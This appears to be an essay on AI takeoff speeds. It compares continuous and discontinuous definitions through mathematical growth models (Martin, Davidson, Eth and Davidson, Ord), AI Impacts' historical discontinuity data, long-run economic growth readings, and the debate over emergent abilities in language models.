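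Requiring a larger break would still admit slow takeoffs. If growth leaps tenfold, from 3 to 30 per cent a year, the thousandfold rise still takes 26 years. The length of the takeoff depends on the growth rate after the break, not on its ratio to the old rate. To exclude slow cases, the definition would also need a minimum speed.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | d*I*/d*t* = *I*², with a three-year unit: from 100 to 1,000 in 10 days | Growth switches from 3 per cent a year to 10 per cent an hour: a thousandfold rise in 3 days |
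| Slow | Steady growth of 3 per cent a year: a thousandfold rise in 234 years | Growth switches from 3 to 6 per cent a year: a thousandfold rise in about 118 years |

Both cases in the right-hand column are hard takeoffs under the discontinuity definition, and both cases in the top row are hard under the elapsed-time definition. The two definitions therefore classify the ten-day curve and the 118-year one differently. Few people would describe 118 years of growth as a hard takeoff, so the ten-day curve is the case that matters.

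### Martin's model of a gradual switch

In *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Martin built a small model that treats the suddenness of recursive self-improvement and its strength as separate settings. He starts from Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. He assumes that the outside world applies a constant effort *c* and that intelligence, for which he uses computing speed as a stand-in, is currently growing exponentially. Both can be true only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. When an AI adds its own intelligence to the effort, the equation becomes

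d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I* = *cI* + *I*².

The second term is the hyperbolic curve from the ten-day example. In Bostrom's scenario, as Martin reads it, this term appears all at once when the first AGI comes online. Martin phases it in instead:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI* + *s* × *f*(*I*) × *I*².

Here *f*(*I*) is the fraction of the AI's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. Martin assumes that self-improvement resembles most other technological capabilities, so he gives *f* the S-shaped logistic form, which rises from 0 to 1:

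*f*(*I*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*(*I* − *G*))).

*G* is the level of intelligence he identifies with AGI, and *d* sets how suddenly the switch happens. If *G* = 3 and *d* = 1, an AI at level 2 can use 27 per cent of its intelligence on itself, and an AI at level 4 can use 73 per cent. With *d* = 10, these figures are below 0.01 per cent and above 99.99 per cent. An infinite *d* gives a step, which is Bostrom's scenario. At *d* = 0 the formula would give one half at every level, but Martin sets *f* to zero in his code so that this run represents a world without self-improvement.

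He first varied *d* and held everything else fixed. The more gradual the switch, the earlier growth rose above the exponential trend and the more smoothly it passed into the new mode. The AI reached the AGI level at *t* = 1.5 with *d* = 0.5, but only after *t* = 2 with a sudden switch. Self-improvement contributes nothing before *G* under a sudden switch, but a gradual one raises *f* above zero earlier, so self-improvement has already been helping for some time when the AI reaches *G*. This reproduces Christiano's claim that a "slow" takeoff changes the world sooner. Changing the outside effort or the level required for AGI mostly moved the curves earlier or later without altering their slope.

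The strength *s* behaves differently. Martin ran the model with *s* at 2 and at 0.5, and later, in reply to a reader, at 0.1. At 0.1 the takeoff was much slower even when self-improvement arrived fairly abruptly. He was less sure that *s* captures what people mean by the speed of a takeoff, but the algebra supports him. After a sudden switch at level *G*, the time left until the curve becomes vertical is

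(1/*c*) × ln(1 + *c*/(*sG*)).

With *c* = 1 and *G* = 3, this is 0.065 units at *s* = 5 and 1.47 units at *s* = 0.1. The switch is equally sudden in both cases, but what follows takes about 23 times as long when *s* = 0.1.

For his last runs Martin set *s* = 5, *c* = 1, the starting level at 1 and *G* = 3, and recorded how long each doubling took. Without self-improvement, a doubling takes about 0.7 units. He then made what he calls "the irresponsible assumption" that the model describes the real economy and that this baseline doubling takes a little over 23 years, or growth of about 3 per cent a year. The most gradual continuous run doubled in 9 years, then 4, then about 1. The discontinuous run, as he reports it, doubled in 23 years, then 23, then about 1.

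The second 23-year doubling seems too long. The switch comes at level 3, partway through the doubling from 2 to 4, and nearly all of the remaining growth to 4 happens at the new speed. With the stated settings, this doubling takes 0.42 units, or about 14 years, of which 13.5 pass before the switch. The discontinuous run's doubling times are then 23, 14 and about 1 year. The contrast with the gradual run is smaller than Martin reported but still clear, because the discontinuous run has nothing like the gradual run's four-year doubling between its last two.

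Martin says he chose the settings fairly randomly, that they were only the second set he tried, and that a low *d* did not produce the pattern until he also made *s* fairly high. The runs therefore show that a simple equation can generate both kinds of history, but they are not evidence about which one to expect.

With the same settings, the curve goes from the AGI level to infinity in about 2.1 years after a sudden switch. After a gradual one, *f* is between one half and 1 from that level onwards, so the same climb takes between 2.1 and 4.2 years. Suddenness therefore changes the time after AGI by a factor of two at most, but it changes the time before AGI far more. The gradual run completes its three doublings in about 14 years, when the discontinuous run still hasn't completed its first.

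### Practical discontinuity

One reader of Martin's post thought the two camps disagreed mainly about locality rather than about how long a takeoff would last. Martin replied that locality depends largely on the shape of the curve. He uses the term *practical discontinuity* for when a single project seems, to the outside world, to explode out of nowhere. He says a real discontinuity in the capacity for self-improvement is sufficient to produce one, but so is a steep enough curve.

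Suppose two projects follow the ten-day curve, one two months behind the other. The leader starts about 6 per cent ahead. Two months is 1/18 of a three-year unit, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + *I*/18, where *I* is the leader's level. The leader is twice as capable as the follower when it reaches 18, and eleven times as capable when it reaches 180. When it reaches 1,000, the follower is still below 18. The lead grows this much even though the lag stays at two months and neither project makes a breakthrough that the other misses. Under exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at about 6 per cent.

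Martin suggests that Yudkowsky may have moved in this direction since 2008, and that by 2020 he may have expected a local explosion whether it came from a discontinuity or from fast enough continuous progress. Martin also suspects that people disagree about discontinuities and about the speed after self-improvement begins, where their estimates may differ by orders of magnitude.

A steep curve creates a practical discontinuity only if rivals remain far enough behind the leading project. The two-month lag may shrink as the curve steepens if the leading project publishes its methods or sells access to a system that rivals can use for their own research. Neither the discontinuity definition nor a definition based on elapsed time alone accounts for this sharing of methods and systems.

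### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the first detailed attempts to put numbers on a continuous AI takeoff. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. Ten times the compute counts as the same gain as the same compute with algorithms ten times as efficient.

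The model's first input is the size of the gap between the two levels, which Davidson estimated at one to nine orders of magnitude of effective compute, most likely around four (a factor of 10,000). The second is how fast developers cross that gap. Their speed depends on spending, better chips and better algorithms, and AI gradually takes over more of the research that produces the chips and algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was about three years for the crossing, with superintelligence one to twelve months after that.

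An example shows why the final stage is short. Suppose 20,000 researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If further improvements are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so a tenth of the compute used to train the first AGI might run 100 million copies. If each copy did as much research as a person, the next doubling would take weeks.

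That last condition is doubtful, since some research steps may have to wait for experiments, chips or people. The model represents this with a standard economic formula in which ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace another. Davidson used ρ = −0.5, which means that with two equally weighted inputs, even an unlimited supply of one can raise output at most fourfold while the other stays fixed. So 100 million artificial researchers could raise output much less than one might expect from their number, until AI learns to do the remaining steps too.

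In the report, written in early 2023, Davidson put human-level AI in the early 2040s and guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, a guess that looked late within months. In his model, spending on compute suddenly starts to grow faster at the wake-up. This puts a kink in the inputs, but the returns to effective compute stay smooth. The model can show that a continuous takeoff might take only a few years, but it can't show that takeoff will be continuous, because Davidson assumed smooth returns.

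### When software improvement feeds on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a narrower case, in which AI can do all the work of AI research and development and the stock of hardware stays fixed from then on. Further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that developers build around a model.

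Their toy example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, developers can run AI twice as efficiently, so the same hardware runs two AIs. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six, and then four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down, or fizzles. But if each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take only eight months in total. The doublings get faster only if the number of papers required grows by less than a factor of two each time.

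Outside the toy example, they use *r* for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The condition for an explosion is *r* > 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. In the family of equations d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*^*p*, this corresponds to *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. The table shows the effect of different values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes a month and *r* stays constant.

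| *r* | *p* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. In a rougher comparison of algorithms in general, the median class improved by 28 per cent a year while the workforce grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson's best guess, which allows for new capabilities and for improvements that multiply one another, is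 about 1 to 4.

They then reduce it, because past researchers had more compute every year and could run more and larger experiments. Each increase in the scale of hardware may also have brought new easy discoveries, which researchers with fixed hardware would not get. However, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. After weighing these points, Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 0.5 to 2.

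In the table, that range stretches from 85 years to a little over three months. At the slow end, software improves linearly, and at the fast end it grows toward infinity. The estimate makes a steep continuous takeoff plausible, but it doesn't establish that one is likely. As they point out, the argument doesn't require a jump, because it relies on ordinary software improvements feeding back into the research. They also note that a fizzle could be fast for a while. At *r* = 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

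Training time is another obstacle, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Diminishing returns and the 2026 models

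A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also makes the efficiency of AI the thing that grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this approach gets explosive growth out of an economic theory that seems to forbid it. In the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth, technology *A* improves according to

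d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work: if it is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is above zero and reflects the fact that new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth can't even keep up an exponential pace.

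Automation changes the result because the number of researchers is no longer fixed. If *A* is the efficiency with which AI uses compute, and *C* is the compute available, then the supply of AI researchers is *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, the exponent on *A* is 1.3 and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. If β is 1, the exponent is 0.8 and growth stays below exponential. Returns diminish in both cases, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion. A skeptic would have to show that they get harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce can compensate.

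Ord adds that this is strictly a model of an explosion in labour, because every AI in it is as good at research as a human and only their number grows. It may be something of a lower bound, since it doesn't model how AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### When growth can become vertical

Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, also questions whether growth faster than exponential must lead to a vertical line. It always does in the equations above, but only because they raise *A* to a power. For a general rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the total time *A* takes to climb to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level to infinity, which adds up the time for each small gain. The curve has a *singularity*, a date at which it becomes vertical, only if this total is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting at 1, the total is 1, as in the ten-day example.

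For *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A* the total is infinite, although growth is still faster than exponential. Starting from 2, capability squares every 0.69 units of time, passing through 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It soon becomes very large, but it remains finite at every date.

An AI has to design its successor, and developers have to train and install it before it can design the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the *generation time*. Suppose each generation adds the square of its current capability, the same rule as in the ten-day curve but applied in steps. Capability then goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. If a generation takes six months, a thousandfold rise takes two years. Capability stays finite however long the process runs, so no singularity can occur while the generation time stays fixed.

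These steps complicate the contrast between a curve and a jump. The rule never changes, and anyone who knows it can calculate the next value. Yet one release has a capability of 42 and the next has 1,806, with no system in between. There is no discontinuity relative to the rule, but users would experience a 43-fold jump. Ord counts larger jumps between releases among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

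A singularity requires the loop to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in capability have an infinite sum. Even a capability that grows by towers of exponentials therefore has no singularity if the generation time falls only as 1/*n*, where *n* counts the generations.

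This sets a demanding condition for Eth and Davidson's reply about training time. The curve becomes vertical only if the runs keep shortening indefinitely, and quickly enough, for instance by a fixed percentage each time. Ord considers that very unlikely, and Eth and Davidson don't claim it would happen.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. Such a singularity comes from the choice of measure and doesn't imply unlimited intelligence.

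### What stops the curves

These models can be useful even if capability never becomes infinite. A hyperbolic curve may fit well over a large range and then stop fitting, as exponential curves do when a growing population runs out of room. The length of a takeoff depends on where the curve stops fitting.

Ord expects the generation time to have a minimum. Developing a new method of making chips takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones continue. If each loop multiplies capability by a fixed factor and can't become any shorter, growth becomes exponential at machine speed. Ord thinks the likely sequence is exponential growth at human speed, a period of accelerating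 growth as AI takes over the research, much faster exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

A minimum time per generation would slow the rise on the ten-day curve. From level 18 onwards, each doubling on that curve takes a month or less. If a generation can't take less than a month and each one doubles capability, the rise from 100 to 1,000 lasts a little over three months instead of ten days, which is still shorter than many legislative sessions.

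Capability may also have a ceiling. Eth and Davidson's *r* must eventually fall to zero on fixed hardware, because any software can do only so much with the same hardware. They see no good reason for the limit to lie just above human level, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough for science and engineering. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including a lack of training data in some fields and the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute. An explosion could stall at one of these well before it reached the limits of intelligence. In the ten-day example, a ceiling at twenty times the starting level would prevent the rise from 100 to 1,000.

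Even with these limits, continuous growth need not be slow. Ord's last example doesn't require growth to accelerate. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

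## Can data tell a discontinuity from a steep curve?

Applying the discontinuity definition means estimating the earlier trend in progress from data and judging whether a new result breaks it. AI Impacts has tried this for technologies from the pyramids to superconductors, and economists have tried it for thousands of years of economic growth. In both cases, analysts can find either a break or an unbroken curve in the same record, depending on which trend they extend.

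### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years: how long the jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the time that actually passed. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records only discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years "large".

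The arithmetic is easy once the researchers have decided what the earlier pace was. They assume that a trend is a straight line or an exponential unless it is very clearly something else. After one surprising data point they keep the old trend, and after two in a row they generally start a new, faster one. In a sparse or noisy record, a point can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising, so they call a discontinuity "robust" only if they judge that the new point clearly departs from an established trend.

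AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was large and robust. All the large, robust discontinuities came from ten events, including the pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental ballistic missile. On average, such discontinuities accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

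The figure of 12 out of 38 is something like an upper bound on how often technology in general jumps, because the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities and pursued the ones that looked promising and had data. Even so, Katja Grace (2020), who reported the results for AI Impacts in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concludes that large discontinuities are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

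Measuring in years also makes discontinuities much easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. If a measure grows by 0.4 per cent a year, a sudden rise of 4 per cent is a ten-year discontinuity. If it doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a 1,024-fold rise. A tenfold rise overnight would be a discontinuity of only 3.3 years, too small for AI Impacts to record. A fast-moving field can therefore have large jumps and still look continuous.

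The measure can also miss a sudden change that follows a long pause. AI Impacts subtracts the years that actually passed from the years' worth of progress made, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once gives a discontinuity of zero.

### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, is the clearest case of a result that depends on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest battleships, because there is no long record of the largest ships of all kinds. On an old measure of cargo capacity, the *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons, about six times the previous naval record of 3,759 tons, set in 1852.

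AI Impacts calculates that the ship was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend. For a sixfold increase to take that long, naval ships would have to grow by about 0.4 per cent a year. But between 1804 and 1852, the record rose from 2,530 to 3,759 tons, or about 0.8 per cent a year. Extrapolating from that period alone roughly halves the discontinuity, to a little over 210 years.

Fitting a hyperbola changes the result far more. If we plot 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage, the naval records fall roughly in a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. Eleven naval ships were at least ten years early on the exponential, but none was that early on the hyperbola. With the same data, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years early instead of 416.

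AI Impacts points out that 11 years is the largest discontinuity possible on this curve at that date, because the curve reaches infinity 11 years later. Even a ship of a million tons would have been at most 11 years early, so the 11-year figure doesn't mean the actual ship was nearly on schedule.

The same thing would happen with AI on the hyperbolic curve that goes from 100 to 1,000 in ten days. When capability reaches 100, the curve is due to reach infinity in eleven days. If capability then leapt overnight to a million, it would skip at most eleven days of predicted progress, even though the curve predicted a level of only about 110 for the next day. Near the end of a hyperbola, then, we can't recognise a discontinuity by counting the years of progress it skips. We would have to compare the new level with the predicted one, and in this example the new level is about 9,000 times as high.

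The hyperbola soon stopped fitting the ship data. By many measures, shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern*, which was a commercial failure. A forecaster in 1860 who trusted the better-fitting curve would have been badly wrong about the next decade.

### What to measure

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, put the speed of a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But Grace notes that a 98-word message took 16 hours to send. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, so the cable may have brought no progress for long messages.

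The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. One can find a jump almost anywhere with an ingenious enough choice of measure, so the researchers deliberately avoided measures such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered which shop sold seltzer most cheaply.

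Some measures jump because they exclude a technology until it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that with enough range, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of ocean liners. By the first non-stop crossing in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and the record moved ahead by 351 years. Steady improvements in speed and range seem enough to explain the jump.

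Ballistic missiles did the same in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so had to break the speed record by a wide margin. Extending the record for military deliveries across the Atlantic would not have predicted the jump, but Grace thinks that someone who had watched the speed of rockets rise could plausibly have predicted it. This weakens the link between discontinuity and surprise, which was the main reason to base the definition on a discontinuity.

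AI could produce a jump of this kind. Suppose a laboratory counts the research projects its AI completes without help, and each project has twenty steps. The count could stay near zero for years while the AI improves at every step, then rise steeply once it rarely fails at any of them. Tracking the AI's performance on individual steps would give much better warning than counting finished projects.

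### Kinks and gaps in the record

AI Impacts designed its measure to find jumps, so it can easily miss a change in the rate of progress. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year just before the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 afterwards, about ninety times as fast. Yet the record has no ten-year discontinuities if we treat it as one straight line, because the fast records came so close together that none was far from the long-run average. Splitting it into several lines produces four discontinuities, the largest of them 25 years, but the change in rate is far more striking than any of these jumps.

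Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. In superconductors, the 1987 jump equaled 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and the record temperature went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7.

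Part of the overlap may come from gaps in the data. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year, and the rate suddenly increases to 20 units a year with no jump in the level. If the next reading comes two years later, the measure has gained 40 units, which would have taken 40 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' method subtracts the two years that passed and gives a discontinuity of 38 years. With monthly readings, the same gain would look like a sudden change in slope.

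### Is continuity in the world or in the forecast?

One commenter on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* doubted that continuity is a feature of the world. He argued that even a computer's sudden change of state is a smooth movement of electrons when viewed closely enough, while the step from people with pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant on an evolutionary timescale. He imagined a program that gained total power within a millisecond and asked what evidence could refute someone who insisted that the improvement had been continuous, only very fast.

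Martin accepted much of this. He replied that "continuous" is a vague, high-level description of whether events carry on an existing trend, and that it makes more sense for thinking about predictions than for understanding the past. He added that evidence about how the systems worked could also help. If some AIs tried to improve themselves but soon stopped making progress, while others kept improving indefinitely, he would call the progress discontinuous.

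His reply keeps the concept usable, but whether an event counts as a discontinuity now depends on the forecaster. It can be one for someone who expected exponential growth and not for someone who expected a hyperbola. The claim can still be tested if forecasters write down their curves beforehand. Afterwards, someone can always find a smooth curve through every point. AI Impacts partly guards against this by choosing the trend for each data point from the record up to that time, although its researchers make that choice knowing what came next.

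### Three readings of economic history

World output is the longest record for testing these ideas. Martin remarks that we could call its history continuous, because it fits a single hyperbolic trend, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divides two million years of output into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and it grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson thinks this weakly suggests that a new mode might appear within the next century, with output doubling in a matter of days. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted in June 1998, he had put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. The range is bound to be wide because there are so few past transitions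 to estimate from.

Hanson's growth modes can begin without a jump or a kink. In one version of his model, world output is a sum of exponentials that have all been growing since the beginning. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units grows by 0.1 per cent a year, and a new sector of one unit grows by 4 per cent. Total output grows by 0.10 per cent a year at the start, 0.28 per cent after a century, about 2 per cent after 177 years and 3.8 per cent after 250. The growth rate rises almost fortyfold without a sudden step. Someone who noticed the new sector could have predicted the transition two centuries in advance, even though extrapolating total output would have missed it.

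David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, reads the same history as a single noisy hyperbola. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1+*B*),

where *y* is world output and *s* sets the overall pace. Dividing by *y* shows that the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, so growth is faster than exponential if *B* is above zero. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long.

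His full model adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. On a suitable graph the hyperbola is a straight line, and output follows it so closely that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations". Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. This is weaker evidence against a break than it seems, because the model was fitted to data that include the industrial revolution. When the model is fitted only to earlier data, the industrial revolution and the period after it come out above the 90th percentile, which would have made them surprising but not inconceivable.

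The hyperbola is also hard to reconcile with recent growth. It reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047, yet output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Roodman replies that the steady growth is the real puzzle, since economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it seems, and that output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

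Roodman is right to be cautious, because an earlier hyperbolic extrapolation failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. By the time Roodman wrote, population growth had slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

Mathematically, the two readings are closer than they look. For any time *t* before 1,

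1/(1 − *t*) = ∫ e^(−*u*(1−*t*)) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to infinity.

The left side is the simplest hyperbola. The right side adds up exponentials with every possible growth rate *u*, where the faster ones start out smaller. A hyperbola is therefore a sequence of growth modes too closely spaced to tell apart. Roodman similarly observes that if Hanson's revolutions kept arriving ever faster, they would add up to a singularity. We can't tell from three modes in two million years whether history contains a few widely spaced modes or a great many.

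A third reading is that growth isn't exponential either, at least in productivity. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so the long-run graph consists of straight lines joined at kinks. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that additive growth fits the data better than exponential growth, and that professional forecasts are consistent with it.

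| Reading | How growth works | The industrial revolution | A surge caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A few exponential modes | The start of a new mode | Another new mode |
| Roodman | One hyperbola with random shocks | A wobble around the trend | A return to the long-run trend |
| Philippon | Straight lines joined at kinks | A kink | Another kink |

Economists can't easily rule out a whole family of curves, either. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than people might suppose, and finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a "phase transition", which would be a discontinuity. Part of the dispute was about a model in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power *B*, and whether *B* is exactly 1. A reply in the comments points out that any *B* above zero leads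 to a singularity, so evidence against a value of 1 doesn't rule out a singularity.

Hanson's forecast is hard to classify. He is the best-known critic of hard takeoff, but he expects a new growth mode, with doublings in months or less, that would count as a discontinuity under Martin's definition. Martin elsewhere lists him with Christiano among those who expect continuous progress. The confusion arises because Hanson objects to hard takeoff on the grounds of locality, which Martin's definition leaves out.

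### When a kink and a curve fit the same data

The economic record contains few transitions, but AI researchers could face the same problem even with a measure they test every week. Suppose capability follows the three-year hyperbola, starting at 1 and reaching infinity at the end of the third year. It is 1.5 after one year and 3 after two. An analyst might instead conclude that capability grew by 50 per cent in the first year, which ended with a breakthrough, and has doubled every year since.

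Over the first two years, the analyst's kinked curve differs from the true curve, a hyperbola, by no more than about 6 per cent. If the tests have errors of 10 per cent, a handful of readings can't tell the two apart. But the curves give very different forecasts. Nine months later, capability is 12 on the hyperbola and only about 5 on the kinked curve. By the end of the third year, the hyperbola is infinite and the kinked curve gives 6. The data can distinguish the curves only when little time is left to use the result.

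The starting dates that analysts choose can also make a smooth curve appear to have a kink. On the same hyperbola, growth averages about 73 per cent a year over the first two years but is 100 per cent over the second year alone. Growth did speed up, but it did so smoothly throughout, with no break at the start of the second year. We should expect a faster recent growth rate both from a kink and from a curve whose growth rate rises smoothly.

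Capability has no natural unit, and a change of scale can turn one kind of smooth curve into another. The hyperbola becomes a straight line if we score each system by −1/*I* instead of *I*, and an exponential becomes a straight line if we use logarithms. So a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" or "hyperbolically" is partly a claim about the scale. Jumps and kinks remain, however, if the new scale is a smooth function of the old one and always rises with it. This is an advantage of the discontinuity definition, but it disappears if the scoring rule itself contains a threshold.

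### Jumps that come from the scoring

Two of AI Impacts' 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a ten-year discontinuity. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two earlier years of results. This is weak evidence that AI progress will stay continuous, because there are only two trends, both measure narrow skills, and when progress is already fast, only an enormous jump would equal ten years of it.

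The scale also affects what smooth progress looks like. In chess, a difference in rating points corresponds to an expected score in a game. A program rated 400 points below a champion should score about 9 per cent against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent. If programs gain a steady 50 points a year, that improvement takes 16 years, but half of the gain in score comes in roughly six years in the middle, when the programs are close to the champion's level. Someone who watched only the results against champions would see slow progress, then a rapid rise, then slow progress again.

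The debate over language models has been longer. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On short sums, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and then improved sharply. If important abilities arrived like this, developers might train a dangerous model without seeing any warning signs in earlier models.

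Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it earns a point only if all ten are right. Its expected score is then *p*^10:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
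|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

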